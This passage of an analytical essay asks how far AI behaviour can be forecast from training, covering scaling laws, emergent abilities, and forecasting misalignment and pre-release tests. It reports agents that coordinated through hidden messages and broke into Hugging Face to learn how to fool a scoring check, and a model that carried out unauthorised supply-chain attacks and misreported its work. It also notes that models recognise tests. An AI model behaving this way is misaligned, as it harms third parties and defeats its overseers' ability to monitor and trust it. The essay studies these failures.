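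Instead, agents found that they could leave messages in the store. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there within a week. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of those involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

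The number of agents matters because it turns rare behaviour into likely behaviour. Suppose that each agent, working alone, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way to leave messages for others. The chance that at least one of 1,200 agents finds it is:

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

The other agents then only have to find the messages. At OpenAI, more than 50 agents found the new message board within a few hours. Testing a single agent 100 times would miss behaviour this rare about 90 per cent of the time, and would never show what the agents do together.

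The attack was a form of specification gaming. Many of the tasks were impossible by the permitted method, so an agent that kept trying had to look for another way to pass. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden text without doing the tasks. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had got the text. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scoring program had no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

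OpenAI believes the messages began as a side effect of other training. It had trained its models to work with other agents on some tasks through a dedicated tool, and agents without the tool sometimes looked for other ways to cooperate. A model that cooperated only when it had the tool and a model that cooperated whenever it could would both have done well in that training. The first message OpenAI found dates from 12 May, when an agent in a training run asked whether anyone had seen a missing file.

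Once the agents could communicate, they also influenced one another's behaviour. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, and it stopped. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission and resumed. A few agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack quickly joined in.

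Some of this account is less certain than the figures make it seem. The outside researchers did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, so that part rests on OpenAI's own analysis. They also had too many records to read themselves, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. The main sequence of events is better established, because OpenAI and the outside researchers both describe it, and Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were behind it.

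### Are these ordinary engineering faults?

A sceptic could say that all these cases are ordinary engineering faults. Somebody left the coin in the same place, trained a model on bad code or let agents share a software store, and competent engineers would correct the mistake.

The Hugging Face incident gives this objection considerable support. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. A team at OpenAI had noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related fault in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI had also run the test without the safeguards it uses for customers. In later experiments, its standard ChatGPT software and instructions made agents less likely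 to break into other systems during this test, by a factor of up to 100 or more. The company did not run its program for monitoring models' written reasoning on this test either. OpenAI reports that the version in use by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but by then it had used hindsight to improve its monitoring.

But an ordinary fault can still surprise the people who built the system. Bridges have collapsed for reasons that any engineer could understand afterwards. Calling the surprises ordinary therefore doesn't show that makers can foresee what their machines will do, which is the claim at issue.

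These faults also differ from those in a payroll program, where a programmer can usually find the wrong instruction and change it. The CoinRun training program contained no wrong instruction. It raised the agent's score as intended, and the fault came from what the levels had left open. Engineers can change the levels and retrain the agent, but they then have to test it again to find out what it has learned. As the fishing trip shows, the new system may pass those tests and still have the fault. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI itself judged the incident to be as much a failure of alignment as of security. Better isolation would have kept the agents in, but it would not have stopped them from trying to get out.

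OpenAI had told the agents to use only the permitted method and had tried to keep them apart. The National's claim that the systems behaved "exactly as they were designed to" is therefore wrong in the sense that matters for prediction.

People had foreseen the general form of several of these faults. Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that a machine might carry out its stated purpose in ways its owner did not want. Researchers had publicly discussed something like goal misgeneralisation since at least 2016, and Langosco and colleagues set up the coin experiment to demonstrate it. By 2026 OpenAI had spent years looking for ways its models gamed their scores. None of this enabled anyone to predict that agents would form a group of hundreds and attack another company to get past a check that did not exist.

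The people who discovered emergent misalignment, by contrast, were not looking for it. Li and colleagues argue that it is a predictable kind of generalisation, but they worked out how to predict it only after others had found it. Even so, a warning about a general kind of fault can justify precautions before anyone knows the details.

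## How much of a system's behaviour can be forecast from its training?

Developers can forecast a language model's average error quite accurately before they train it. They are much worse at forecasting what it will do in a particular kind of situation, which is what someone deciding whether to trust it usually needs to know.

### Forecasting the average error

Researchers call a language model's average error over a large amount of text the loss. It falls in a regular way as developers make models bigger and train them on more text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), researchers at DeepMind described the pattern with a formula, known as a scaling law:

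L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss.
- E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can always tell which word comes next.
- N is the number of weights, and A/N^α is the extra error due to the network's limited size.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text, and B/D^β is the extra error due to limited training.
- A, B, α and β are constants. Researchers estimate them, along with E, from models they have already trained.

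DeepMind's estimates were 1.69 for E, 406.4 for A, 410.7 for B, 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. For its model Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. A model with a quarter of the weights, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, would need about the same computing, but its loss would be 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

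The researchers tested this idea by training the smaller model, Chinchilla. One of their methods for choosing its size used training runs with at most about a 190th of Gopher's computing. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of exam-like questions.

The general pattern has proved more dependable than the constants. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) had already found that loss falls smoothly as computing increases, but its estimates implied that a developer with ten times the computing should make the model about 5.4 times bigger, while DeepMind's implied about 3.2 times. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted DeepMind's formula to data they had recovered from one of its charts, and estimated E at 1.82 instead of 1.69. Both versions give Chinchilla nearly the same loss, but they imply different limits on how much further any model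 could improve.

Researchers still use the formula. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) looks for ways to estimate its constants with less computing. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted it to a different kind of language model and found similar exponents, although those models did best with two to seven times as much text for the same amount of computing. According to a survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all studies that leave out E find that loss is proportional to computing raised to the power of about −0.05, which means that ten times the computing lowers the loss by about 11 per cent.

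The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a similar formula, with computing in place of N and D, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any of its results, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss on a collection of the company's own code that was not in the training data. It reports that the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI published the forecast only afterwards, and nobody outside the company could check it, but the regularity it relied on is well established.

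OpenAI also forecast how many short programming problems GPT-4 would solve. The forecasts were mostly accurate, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI acknowledged that other abilities were hard to predict. In one task, a model had to say whether a bet had been sensible given the odds, even if it had turned out badly. Earlier models had done worse on this task as they got larger, but GPT-4 did well.

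### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues listed many tasks on which models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, then did much better. The smaller versions of GPT-3, for example, could hardly do three-digit addition, but accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion weights. If abilities really appear this way, researchers cannot predict them by testing small models.

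Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model must get all of them right to score anything, and mistakes at different steps are independent. Its chance of success is then its accuracy per step multiplied by itself ten times:

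| Accuracy per step | Success on all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

When accuracy per step rises steadily from 0.6 to 0.9, success on the whole task rises from 0.006 to 0.35. A small test exaggerates the jump further. A model with a success rate of 0.006 would get every question wrong in more than half of 100-question tests, so it would appear to have no ability.

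Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 per cent of the sudden abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for nearly right answers. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits it got wrong, or used enough questions to detect very low success rates, the improvement became smooth.

This explains many of the jumps, but probably not all. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that models did no better than guessing on some tasks until their loss fell below a certain value, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

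The harsh scoring rule may also be the one that matters. An agent that makes one serious mistake in a ten-step hospital procedure has failed, even if it does the other nine steps well. Even someone who understands the arithmetic may forecast such tasks badly, because small errors in the estimated accuracy per step compound. If that accuracy turns out to be 88 or 92 per cent instead of 90, the success rate on ten steps will be 28 or 43 per cent instead of 35. Forecasters also have to think of measuring the individual steps before they know that the whole task will become possible.

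### Capability trends and expert forecasts

Most of the jumps disappear when results from many tests are averaged. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmark results into its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra, the best model, scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. Projecting GPT-5's score forward at that rate gives about 166 for September 2026, a point below GPT-6 Astra's actual score.

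But the same page reports that progress before April 2024 was only about half as fast. Someone who had continued the earlier rate from GPT-4 would have forecast about 154 for September 2026. The trend has been steady for more than two years, but it changed once, and no one had a formula that predicted the change. A score of 167 also doesn't show whether a model can run a ward's medication round.

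Experts have done worse on individual benchmarks. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from 73 people with experience of forecasting competitions. On average they expected the best MMLU score to be 57.1 per cent in June 2022 and 63.4 per cent in June 2023. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* reported a score of 67.6 per cent for Chinchilla in March 2022, passing the 2023 forecast more than a year early.

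The forecasters were much further off on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reports that they had expected a score of 12.7 per cent, and the best model reached 50.3 per cent. But they overestimated progress on making image classifiers resist deliberate tampering. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts, said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

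### Forecasting misbehaviour from training data

Averages and benchmarks don't show whether a model will deceive or flatter its users after a certain kind of training. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether anyone could predict this before the training. Each question specified a model, a set of fine-tuning examples and a type of misbehaviour. Forecasters gave the probability that the fine-tuning would make that misbehaviour more common.

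To find the right answers, the researchers fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and tested them for 16 types of misbehaviour. Some datasets were harmless, some contained examples of one fault in one subject, and others mixed faulty examples into ordinary training data. They counted a type of misbehaviour as more common only if the increase was statistically significant and larger than harmless fine-tuning normally caused. Misbehaviour increased by this standard in about 22 per cent of the test questions.

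The main measure of a forecaster, AUROC, shows how well it ranks cases. AUROC is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the misbehaviour increased than to a randomly chosen case where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

When simply asked for forecasts, 17 leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast the results of their own fine-tuning scored 0.448, slightly below chance. These models were weaker than the leading ones, so their low score may reflect poorer forecasting ability rather than a lack of self-knowledge.

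Chen and colleagues' own method reached 0.80. It used four facts available before the fine-tuning:

- how often that type of misbehaviour had increased in earlier experiments with other models and data
- how consistently the new data seemed to push a model towards it
- how strongly the data pushed towards any of the 16 types
- how often the model already misbehaved in that way

A language model read the data and estimated the second and third of these. A statistical formula fitted to the earlier experiments then combined all four into a probability. The five strongest models and the datasets in the final test had not been used to fit the formula, so the test showed whether it would work in new cases.

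Most of the formula's success came from estimating how harmful the data was overall. A developer could therefore use it to flag bad data, but it was probably less good at predicting which kind of harm would follow. It also had an advantage over the leading models, which were given only 100 examples from each dataset, while the program that read the data for the formula could search all 1,000. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the four facts, its AUROC rose to 0.785, almost as high as the formula's.

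A score of 0.80 still leaves many mistakes. In a version of the test where the misbehaviour increased in exactly half the cases, the method was right 69.7 per cent of the time. Its Brier score was 0.134, which is better than the score of about 0.17 from always forecasting 22 per cent, but the improvement is too small for a developer to rely on the forecast instead of testing the model.

The researchers also measured misbehaviour only through multiple-choice questions. In one, a user proposes to put all his savings into high-risk investments, and the flattering answer is to tell him his instinct is right. A model's choice of answer may not match how it behaves in a long conversation. When Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove suspicious examples from real training data, the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but a test with open-ended conversations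 showed no clear benefit.

Their results also cover only fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, so they do not show whether anyone could forecast the effects of the long reinforcement learning used to train today's agents. A method that depends on reading the data would presumably miss traits that one model picks up by training on lists of numbers generated by another.

### Distance from the training data

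In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow flaw produces harmful behaviour on many subjects. Li and colleagues tried to forecast which prompts would bring out the harm when a set of training examples is already known to cause it. They proposed that a prompt is riskier the more its representation in the original model resembles those of the training examples.

Inside a network, a prompt becomes a long list of numbers, which gives it a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers averaged these lists over the training prompts, then measured the distance from that average to each new prompt:

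distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between them

A prompt that points in the same direction as the average has a distance of 0, and one at right angles to it has a distance of 1. The researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code or bad advice. They then gave the models 822 prompts from real conversations and had GPT-5.4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 100. Across 12 combinations of models and data, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, so prompts further from the training data generally drew less harmful answers. Before the fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

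The correlation of −0.73 makes individual answers look more predictable than they are. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the harm within groups of up to 20. Averaging removes much of the variation between single prompts, so the correlation measures how well distance predicts a group's average harm. The researchers also reported the layer of each network that gave the best result, although many other layers gave similar results.

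Distance barely predicted the effect of small changes in wording. When the researchers added a few random tokens to the end of a question, the harm in the answers varied by 52 to 74 points on average, depending on the model. The correlation between distance and harm was close to zero, and hardly better when they paraphrased the questions. A more elaborate measure achieved correlations of 0.33 to 0.75, but the researchers had fitted it to answers from the fine-tuned models, so a developer could use it only after creating the misaligned model.

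The distance between training data and test questions helps explain why training on harmful advice causes more misalignment than training on harmful code. Most of the questions researchers use to detect misalignment ask for advice or opinions, so they are closer to the advice data. The measured danger of a dataset therefore depends partly on which questions the tester asks.

Li and colleagues found that a correction for one model could make another worse. When they removed the internal pattern most associated with misalignment in a model trained on bad medical advice, its rate of misaligned answers fell from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent. But the same model's rate rose to 15.3 per cent when they removed a different pattern, which they had found in a model trained on insecure code. Both models had started with the same weights.

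### Prediction after the fact

Li and colleagues' evidence suggests that trained networks do not behave randomly, and that people could eventually work out why they generalise as they do.

Before Jan Betley and his colleagues announced their discovery of emergent misalignment, they showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. The survey was informal, but it is better evidence of what experts could foresee than any explanation written later.

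Even the new methods depend on the discovery of the effect. Li and colleagues chose prompts that an ill-intentioned system could answer harmfully, and they had reason to do so only because they already knew of the effect. Chen and colleagues' forecaster can estimate the chance of 16 types of misbehaviour, but someone has to specify each type first. Chen and colleagues suggest that a later version could predict whether a dataset will cause any misbehaviour.

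Explanations found afterwards are still valuable, because a developer can now check fine-tuning data before using it for signs that it will cause emergent misalignment.

### How well do people guess where a model will fail?

Most people who rely on a model see how it handles a few questions and guess how it will handle others. This works fairly well with people. If a nurse can calculate a complicated dose, her colleagues can safely assume she can calculate a simple one.

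In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan told participants whether a person or system had answered one question correctly, and asked whether this changed their opinion about how that person or system would do on another. They collected about 19,000 of these judgements, covering 79 subjects and tasks.

People generalised from a model's answers in consistent ways, but the models often did not succeed and fail where people expected. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, because its good answers had persuaded them to trust it with questions that it then got wrong. The weaker model had made them cautious.

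Lexin Zhou and colleagues found in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (2024) that people's ideas of which questions were hard predicted where models made more mistakes. But even models that could solve much harder problems were not completely reliable on the easiest ones. Newer models were also more likely to give a wrong answer than to avoid the question, and people who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones.

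Both studies tested models from 2023 or earlier, and current models make far fewer mistakes on such questions. But experts can still mispredict how current agents will behave. Most of Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators wrongly expected the research agents to get stuck in technical errors.

### What tests before release catch

Since nobody can reliably deduce a model's behaviour from its training, developers test the model before they release it. Most tests use prompts written or chosen because they are likely to provoke misbehaviour. These tests can show that a model can misbehave, but not how often it will do so in ordinary use.

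Models can also recognise most tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that GPT-5.2 classified as tests at least 98.9 per cent of the records from each group of ordinary tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its test results will look better than its behaviour in real conversations.

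Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried a more realistic method. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had the new model write another. They counted how often the new answers contained any of 20 types of misbehaviour, and later compared these rates with those seen after the model's release.

When the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time. Predictions based on OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts were right 54 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance.

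The simulation was less good at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It did better on types of misbehaviour whose rates had changed substantially, but a developer does not know in advance which types those will be.

The largest error concerned a behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the simulated software and the real one. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and they report that their method would have revealed it before that model's release, though they worked this out afterwards.

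Rare failures are harder to catch. If something goes badly wrong once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has less than a 10 per cent chance of including a case, yet the real service may quickly handle 10 million. The main study also covered only chatbot conversations, in which a model has far fewer ways to cause harm than it would as an agent.

Testers usually have to build an artificial environment to test agents. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, using simulated security exercises without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in 29.2 per cent of runs the model completed a supply-chain attack that the testers had not authorised, reaching its target by tampering with software the target relied on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did this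 in 6.3 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of tests. In some tests Astra continued after the testers had told it that anything not on their list was off limits.

Yet in OpenAI's own tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. Both findings may be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. A single figure for how well a model behaves may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do in a new setting. The institute added that Astra may have known it was in a simulation, which could have affected its behaviour.

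Later that month, test results led OpenAI to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor model planned for October. According to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had and had not done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe. The Standard's *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision.

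OpenAI called off the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests, which is good evidence that tests can catch a serious fault before it reaches the public. It is also evidence that the fault was hard to foresee, since a company would not normally plan to release a model it expected to fail. OpenAI still had to investigate the cause, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*.

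Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permissions and stopping it from giving up when a task becomes difficult. Someone who knew about this trade-off could have predicted that a more persistent model might exceed its permissions more often. But OpenAI had to test the finished model to find out how often it did so, and whether that was too often. The company then withheld the model from the public, so nobody can compare the test results with how it would have behaved in ordinary use.
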